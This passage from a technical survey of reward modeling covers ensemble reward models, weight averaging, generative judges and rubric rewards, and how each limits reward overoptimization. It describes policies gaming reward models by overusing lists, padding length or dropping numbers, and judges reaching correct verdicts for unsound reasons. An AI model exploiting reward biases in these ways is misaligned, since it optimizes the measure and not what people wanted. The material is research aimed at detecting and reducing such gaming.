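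reward = −β · log(average of exp(−rᵢ/β))

This approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β). This suggests setting λ to 1/(2β) and taking β from the KL penalty, which gives developers one less constant to tune.

That default can be far too harsh. With β = 0.1, λ is 5 and the variance penalty gives answer A a reward of −17, although no member scored it below −1. The full formula gives −0.84. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in some PPO runs with a KL weight of 0.01, where the default would be 50. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the penalized reward can fall below every member's score and that the two uses of β needn't share a value. They still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the distribution's shape. Even a variance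 estimated from five scores has a typical error of about 71%.

### The first ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation like the original experiment on overoptimization. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the ground truth and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five members that started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. The members differed only in their random seed, which determined the head's initial weights and the order of the data.

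When labels were noisy and each ensemble member had 44 million parameters, using an ensemble to choose the best of 12,500 answers gave a final ground-truth reward up to about 75% higher than using a single reward model. (The paper's abstract gives 70%.) Without noise, the improvement was about 30%. With noisy labels, averaging the members' scores still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules did not.

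Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, training on the ensemble's worst-case score or variance-penalized score reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which greatly limited how much the policy improved. The ensemble members' disagreement about the policy's answers grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean score, but only about 20% during training on the variance-penalized score.

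The label noise was random, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so it left out systematic biases that every member of an ensemble could learn.

### Why members share their mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to measure how much it matters whether an ensemble's members come from the same pretraining run. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On summaries, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on which of 16 summaries was best more than half the time.

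They then built two kinds of five-member ensemble. One combined reward models from five pretraining runs, and the other combined five fine-tuned versions of a single pretrained model. In best-of-N sampling on summaries, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by the pretraining ensemble above the starting policy's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for an average single reward model. The rules for combining scores differed little, but the mean was usually at or near the top, and taking the lowest score did worst overall.

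Even pretraining the ensemble members separately didn't prevent every failure. When a policy was trained for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries roughly doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Every ensemble member scored answers with these habits highly, so no rule based on disagreement between members could have penalized them.

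Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of J members has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have an average correlation of ρ, then

error variance of the mean = σ² · [1/J + (1 − 1/J) · ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five members leaves 60% of a single member's error variance, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. The five are therefore equivalent to only about 1.7 independent members. In Afrin and Shihab's test of an ensemble, four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

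They also prove that members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member overrates lists by one point, the differences between their scores stay the same. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that as an ensemble grows, its independent errors average out and training brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the members' shared, biased reward.

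Afrin and Shihab then compared six ways of using five existing evaluators to choose the best of 32 solutions to grade-school math problems. With the mean, the chosen solution was correct for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single evaluators. The other five methods scored between 7.5% and 10.8%, and none was clearly better than the mean. A perfect selector would have scored about 37%. The policy solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so stronger policies could give different results.

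### Cheaper substitutes, including WARM

A five-member ensemble needs about five times as much computing power as a single model to train and to score each answer, and five times the memory if all the members stay loaded. Coste and colleagues consider the extra computation relatively small, because fine-tuning five copies takes much less computing power than pretraining one larger model. But the ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues needed five pretraining runs, which few developers have the resources to do for a large model.

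Putting several heads on a shared transformer reduces the compute an ensemble needs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained policies against three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model, and they reached about the same ground-truth reward as policies trained against three full reward models. The shared model needed one epoch of training, while each full model had three. But because all the heads take the same hidden state as input, they can't correct for information missing from it.

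A Bayesian linear head uses only one set of weights. It estimates how precisely the training pairs determine those weights and assigns more uncertainty to hidden states that point in directions the pairs rarely covered. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared this design with ensembles of small heads, ensembles of lightweight adapters, and a version of DPO's implicit reward that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Bayesian head did best in most, though not all, settings. The starting model and its size had the largest effect on the results. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of small heads, which both keep the transformer frozen, improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model instead of a general language model. The comparison measured accuracy and calibration but didn't train any policies.

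WARM (weight averaged reward models, 2024) merges the members of an ensemble into one network. Developers fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, then average their weights. If they freeze the transformer and train only linear heads, the merged model's score is exactly the mean of the members' scores. If they train the whole network, the score only approximates that mean, and the approximation depends on the members staying close to their common starting point. Training takes as much compute as it does for an ensemble, but scoring an answer takes a single pass. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages the weights of policies, suggests that averaging also reduces variance and makes performance more stable.

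WARM has two drawbacks as a substitute for an ensemble. Models from different pretraining runs can't simply be averaged, because the same weight may have a different function in each, so WARM can't use the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. As Hahami and colleagues point out, it also discards the information in the members' disagreement, so a developer who wants to use the worst-case score or a variance penalty still needs a separate score from each member.

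### When caution penalizes a good answer

Disagreement among members shows that an answer is hard to score, not that it is bad. If the four members that gave answer A a 4 were right, the worst-case rule rejected the best of the three answers because of one mistaken score. Excellent but unusual explanations, such as the sea shanty, are especially likely to divide the members, so a cautious reward can push a policy toward conventional answers. Penalizing the spread in a quantile head can similarly push the policy away from answers that some people love and others dislike.

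Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case rule can reduce performance, although in their PPO experiments it always matched or beat the average single reward model. Their ground truth was another reward model, which may have underrated unusual answers. The mathematics doesn't determine how cautious to be, either. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation leads to nearly the same formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the reward. Rewarding uncertainty could make sense if people label the policy's new answers and correct any mistakes, but it is dangerous when the reward model stays fixed.

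Developers can also use uncertainty to decide which answers people should label, as Laguna and colleagues did for concept scores. If the shanty is good, labeling it can then raise its penalized score. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. Eisenstein and colleagues report the hypothesis that this was because the ensemble members shared a pretrained model. Developers can instead send uncertain cases to a stronger language model to judge, an option Hahami and colleagues attribute to Xu and colleagues (2026).

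## Generative reward models: judgments written out in text

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that evaluates answers by writing text with its existing output layer. Developers give it the user's prompt, one or more answers and instructions for judging them. It writes a critique that ends in a preference or a score, and a short program extracts the result. The model can work through a problem before reaching a verdict, and developers can read its reasons. But writing a judgment takes far more computation than producing a score with a scalar head, and the stated reasons may have had little influence on the verdict.

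### From a written judgment to a number

A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, but policy-gradient training needs a reward for each answer. In the PPO experiments in *R-Align*, the judge compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another model. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and answers much longer than the fixed one also got −1. This reward is informative only while the policy both wins and loses. If the policy wins half its comparisons on a prompt, the reward variance is 1, but if it wins 95% of them, the variance is 0.19.

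A pointwise judge scores each answer separately. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such judge, DeepSeek-GRM, which is built on Google's Gemma 2 27B and gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Adding up the scores from repeated judgments can break the ties that such a coarse scale produces. Suppose four judgments give one explanation of opportunity cost 8, 7, 8 and 6, and another 8, 6, 7 and 6. The explanations tie in two of the four judgments, but the first totals 29 and the second 27.

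Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each judgment so that the order doesn't decide the verdict. For the same reason, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* runs every comparison in both orders and averages the accuracy.

### Prompted and trained judges

The simplest judge is a general chat model with a suitable prompt. It needs no preference data, but training a policy on its judgments can make the policy worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, DPO training on GPT-4o's scores for single answers lowered a policy's average win rate on chat benchmarks from 40.3% to 37.7%.

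Asking the judge to write out its criteria first doesn't always help. On RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without written criteria and 75.9% with its own, while Gemma 2 27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0%. When Liu and colleagues kept only criteria that had led to correct verdicts, GPT-4o scored 77.8% and Gemma 68.0%. A prompted judge can't achieve these last two scores alone, because filtering the criteria requires knowing the right verdicts, but they show the potential gain from better criteria.

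Developers can improve a judge with reinforcement learning on preference labels. The judge is trained as the policy, and a program rewards it when its verdict matches the label. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise and pointwise judges this way in *J1*. They found that the judges improved by learning to outline criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck whether the responses they were judging were correct.

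The judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) solves a reasoning problem itself before comparing the answers. For chat, it writes criteria and assigns them weights. When a user asked about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It rejected a well-organized list because some of the symptoms weren't typical of the disease.

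The judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 judgments written by stronger models, then trains with GRPO on a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The starting model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, scored 85.8% on RewardBench as a prompted judge. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%. Adding written criteria and the separate procedure for reasoning raised it to 90.8%, and also imitating the stronger models before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, although Chen and colleagues call it insufficient.

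They also trained the same starting model to give a verdict without any reasoning. It scored 90.9% on RewardBench, almost as high as the full method. It trailed by more on RM-Bench (75.4% against 79.1%) and on RMB, another benchmark from 2024 (65.9% against 73.0%). Written reasoning therefore seems to help, but someone testing on only one benchmark could easily miss the benefit.

DeepSeek-GRM's reward is also +1 or −1. With two or more answers, the model gets +1 only if it scores the best answer strictly higher than all the others, so a tie for first place counts as a mistake. Without written criteria, its average score on four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

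### What repeated sampling buys and costs

A scalar head gives an answer the same score every time, whereas a judge can write many different critiques of the same answers, and summing their scores often improves accuracy. The table shows DeepSeek-GRM's average over the same four benchmark scores.

| Judgments per item | Sum of all scores | Sum after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
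| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The gain from sampling is smaller when the baseline is a single judgment made without randomness. A judgment that always uses the most probable next token scores 69.9, only 1.1 points below the score from 32 sampled judgments. Most of the gain from sampling comes from the first eight judgments, probably because judgments from the same model share many errors, as members of an ensemble do.

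Filtering the critiques helps more. Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model to predict whether a critique's scores are correct, then kept the half it rated highest. This model has a scalar head, so the most accurate version of DeepSeek-GRM is partly a scalar reward model.

The extra accuracy takes much more computation. A scalar head can score two 500-token answers by processing about 1,000 tokens, plus the prompt, and a transformer can process the tokens of a finished text in parallel. If each critique has 500 tokens, 32 critiques add 16,000 tokens, and the judge must generate each critique one token at a time. Pairwise judging multiplies the computation again, because a group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs. Liu and colleagues name efficiency as a weakness of their method.

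Longer judgments can also improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained and tested judges with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose with the limit. But DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, did worse on 300 RewardBench items than a 236-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned for judging. Using computing power to generate more judgments can work as well as using it to run a larger judge. On RewardBench, 32 judgments from the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM were about as accurate as one from a version with 671 billion parameters.

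### Scalar heads and judges on the same benchmarks

Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model from Gemma 2 27B, using all of the DeepSeek-GRM training data that suited this design. The scalar and generative designs had different strengths.

| Benchmark | Scalar head | Judge, one judgment | Judge, 32 judgments with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
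| PPE, human votes | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

The scalar head did better on both parts of PPE, even against 32 filtered judgments. Its lead on correctness is surprising, since written reasoning should help most with answers that a program can check. RM-R1 did much better on such questions. Its best version, built on a reasoning model, scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, compared with 73% for the best earlier model. One likely reason is that RM-R1 solves the problem before judging the answers, while DeepSeek-GRM writes criteria and critiques without solving it first.

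Training data can matter more than the design. The best judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, built on Qwen3 8B, scored 75.7% on RM-Bench, ahead of every scalar model in the paper's comparison. That comparison didn't include Skywork's newer scalar models. One of them, also built on Qwen3 8B but trained on far more preference data, averages 82.6% over the benchmark's easy, normal and hard pairs.

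Judges do better in some areas. In Malik and colleagues' ranking on RewardBench 2, LMUnit, a judge with 72 billion parameters, scored 87.2% on factuality and 90.1% on ties, while the leading scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6% and 81.2%. The scalar model still had the higher overall score, 84.1% to 82.1%.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The main objection to generative reward models is that a correct verdict doesn't imply sound reasoning. A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts might pick the longer answer, then write criteria that support its choice. If the longer answer is usually better, this earns a high reward. The critique can then mislead a developer who relies on it to explain the verdict.

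*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* tests for this problem and introduces a training method, STEP-GRM, to reduce it. The judge lists criteria, labels each one as a win for answer A, a win for answer B or a tie, and then gives an overall verdict. It first learns this format from examples written by a larger Qwen model. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with two training signals in addition to the reward for a correct verdict.

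One signal teaches the judge which criteria to use. After the judge has written an evaluation, the training program computes each token's probability twice, with and without a reference list of criteria in the input. Each token then gets the weight

weight = σ(5 · [log p(with reference) − log p(without reference)])

A token that is twice as likely with the reference gets a weight of 0.97, while one that is half as likely gets 0.03. Training uses these weights to move the judge toward choices the reference supports, and the finished judge works without the reference.

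The other signal checks the decision on each criterion. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, called the probe, takes the prompt, both answers and one criterion, and chooses A, B or a tie. The input excludes the judge's other decisions and overall verdict, so the probe can't copy them. The judge's reward from this signal is the share of its decisions that match the probe's. Suppose a judge prefers A on all five of its criteria, but the probe chooses A on three, B on one and a tie on one. The judge gets 0.6 for its decisions, plus 1 if the overall verdict is correct and up to 0.2 for following the format. The probe stays fixed during this training, so the two models can't drift toward the same errors.

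The table shows results on held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. Another language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned the explanations into reference evaluations and compared the judges' criteria and decisions with those evaluations.

| Training | Correct verdicts | Criteria consistent with references | Correct decisions on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
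| Fine-tuning only | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
| Reward for verdicts alone | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| Both signals added | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |
| Without the reference criteria | 76.15% | 28.76% | 63.37% |
| Without the probe | 75.56% | 32.47% | 56.45% |

Rewarding only the verdicts made them more accurate but made the reasons worse. Adding the two signals reversed the decline in the reasons. In the last two rows, removing the reference criteria mainly hurt the choice of criteria, and removing the probe mainly hurt the decisions, which suggests that each signal worked as intended. The full method still got about a third of the decisions wrong. Qwen models also supplied the training examples, the probe and the final measurements, so some of the gain could come from tendencies these models share.

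DPO with the full method's 8-billion-parameter judge also raised the average win rate of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct from 40.3% to 48.8%. Using a scalar Skywork model instead gave 47.1%, and using the 4-billion-parameter judge gave 46.9%. The experiment doesn't include a policy trained with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts, so it can't show whether better reasons caused the improvement.

### Do sound reasons lead to better policies?

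*R-Align* investigates that question. In its example of a bad reason, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical. The judge prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points. A policy trained with this judge could learn to add bullet points rather than to show sympathy.

To measure how often this happens, the paper counts a judgment as sound only if the verdict is correct and the critique gives the same decisive reasons as a reference. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references from known labels or from annotators' comments, then checked the critiques against them. Its checks agreed well with human checks (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), though the comparison covered only 53 examples.

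Many correct verdicts had unsound reasons. RRM-32B, an open judge with 32 billion parameters, was correct on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but 59% of its correct verdicts failed the check. RM-R1's failure rate was 33% or 51%, depending on the starting model. Some verdicts may have failed unfairly, because there can be several good reasons for a preference and the reference might give only one. The paper acknowledges this but argues that it matters little, since the strongest language models mostly agree with the references.

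The paper's training method, also called R-Align, rewards a judge only when both its verdict and its reasons pass. The table compares this method with training on verdicts alone. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training Qwen3 8B with PPO. The last column gives the trained policy's average score on eight tests, compared with 53.9 before training.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct with sound reasons | Trained policy |
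|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | collapsed |

At 14 billion parameters, training on verdicts alone again produced better verdicts but worse reasons, while at 8 billion it changed little on this benchmark. R-Align produced the better policy at both sizes. Most of the improvement was on chat tests, and scores on competition mathematics stayed level or fell.

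On HelpSteer3, the policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.947 with the share of all pairs that the judge got right for sound reasons, but only 0.366 with the judge's accuracy. There were only seven policies, and the contrast depends largely on the one trained with RRM-32B. That judge had above-average accuracy, but the policy got much worse even as its reward kept rising. Without that policy, the published figures give a correlation of 0.90 for sound reasons and 0.81 for accuracy, a difference that means little with six policies.

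The collapse still matters because developers most want to predict this kind of failure, and checking the reasons gave a warning that measuring accuracy did not. But one collapse can't establish a general rule. RRM-32B differs from the other judges in both its training and its reasons, and either could have caused the failure.

### Rubrics as rewards

A judge's task becomes narrower if it gets the criteria in advance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a judge a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt and uses the resulting scores to train a policy with GRPO. Unlike the fixed attributes of a structured head, the criteria can be specific to one question. With a verdict of 1 or 0 on each criterion, a typical reward is

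reward = (sum of weight × verdict) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric for explaining opportunity cost gives 5 points for defining it as the value of the best alternative given up, 3 for an everyday example and −4 for confusing it with the price paid. An answer with only the definition gets 5/8, or 0.63. One that has the definition and an example but also makes the mistake gets 4/8, or 0.50.

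Experts can write rubrics for important subjects, as physicians did for the medical conversations in HealthBench. But judges can be inconsistent even with a good rubric. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a judge repeat its verdicts and found that more than 40% of the HealthBench criteria gave unstable results during training.

Unstable verdicts can look like useful reward variance. If q is the chance that the judge passes a particular answer on one criterion, then

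variance of verdicts = variance of q between answers + average of q(1 − q)

Suppose a judge decides at random whether each answer is "clear." Every q is 0.5, so the variance is 0.25, all of it noise. If the judge instead always passes half the answers and always fails the rest, the variance is still 0.25, but all of it is signal. With one verdict per answer, the two cases look the same. Averaging five verdicts per answer cuts the variance to 0.05 in the first case and leaves it at 0.25 in the second.

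RAR² uses repeated verdicts to estimate how much of each criterion's variance is noise, and drops criteria that are probably more noise than signal. On five test sets covering medicine, law, finance and other professional work, this raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 30.6 to 33.7 and that of a 30-billion-parameter policy from 43.9 to 47.5. The baseline also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain came from dropping criteria. With 16 answers, ten criteria and five repetitions, the method needs 800 verdicts for one prompt. Going from five repetitions to seven made almost no difference. Removing the randomness from the judge's output made its verdicts more stable but reduced their agreement with experts by more than 15%.

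Rubrics written by language models are cheaper but often contain unnecessary criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is "Canberra" and the rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, so a wrong answer in the preferred style gets 2/3, while a correct answer that lacks the style gets 1/3.

Their method adds a criterion only if it passes two tests. Suppose the task is to pick the prime number from 21, 27 and 29, and the proposed criterion asks for at least two reasoning steps. In the first test, a language model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it to break the criterion. The edit may remove all the reasoning, and this can make the answer so much worse that almost any criterion would seem useful. In the second test, the model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, such as "29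 is the only option not divisible by 3," then edits it to meet the criterion. The extra step doesn't improve this answer, so the method rejects the criterion.

With these rubrics, a judge picked the better answer 79.2% of the time on average over nine test sets, compared with 71.1% for rubrics from a simple prompt. Three models trained to write rubrics did worse than the simple prompt, at 65% to 68%. These scores may underestimate the three models, because Yang and colleagues paired every rubric with the same outside judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one of the three together with its own judge. *C2* (2026) addresses poor rubrics differently, by training the judge to assess each rubric and reject misleading ones.

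Yang and colleagues' rubrics also produced better policies, but part of the gain came from longer answers. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 27.8% to 47.1%. After a correction for length, it rose from 29.1% to 38.5%, about half as much. A rubric can reward length without mentioning it, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion.
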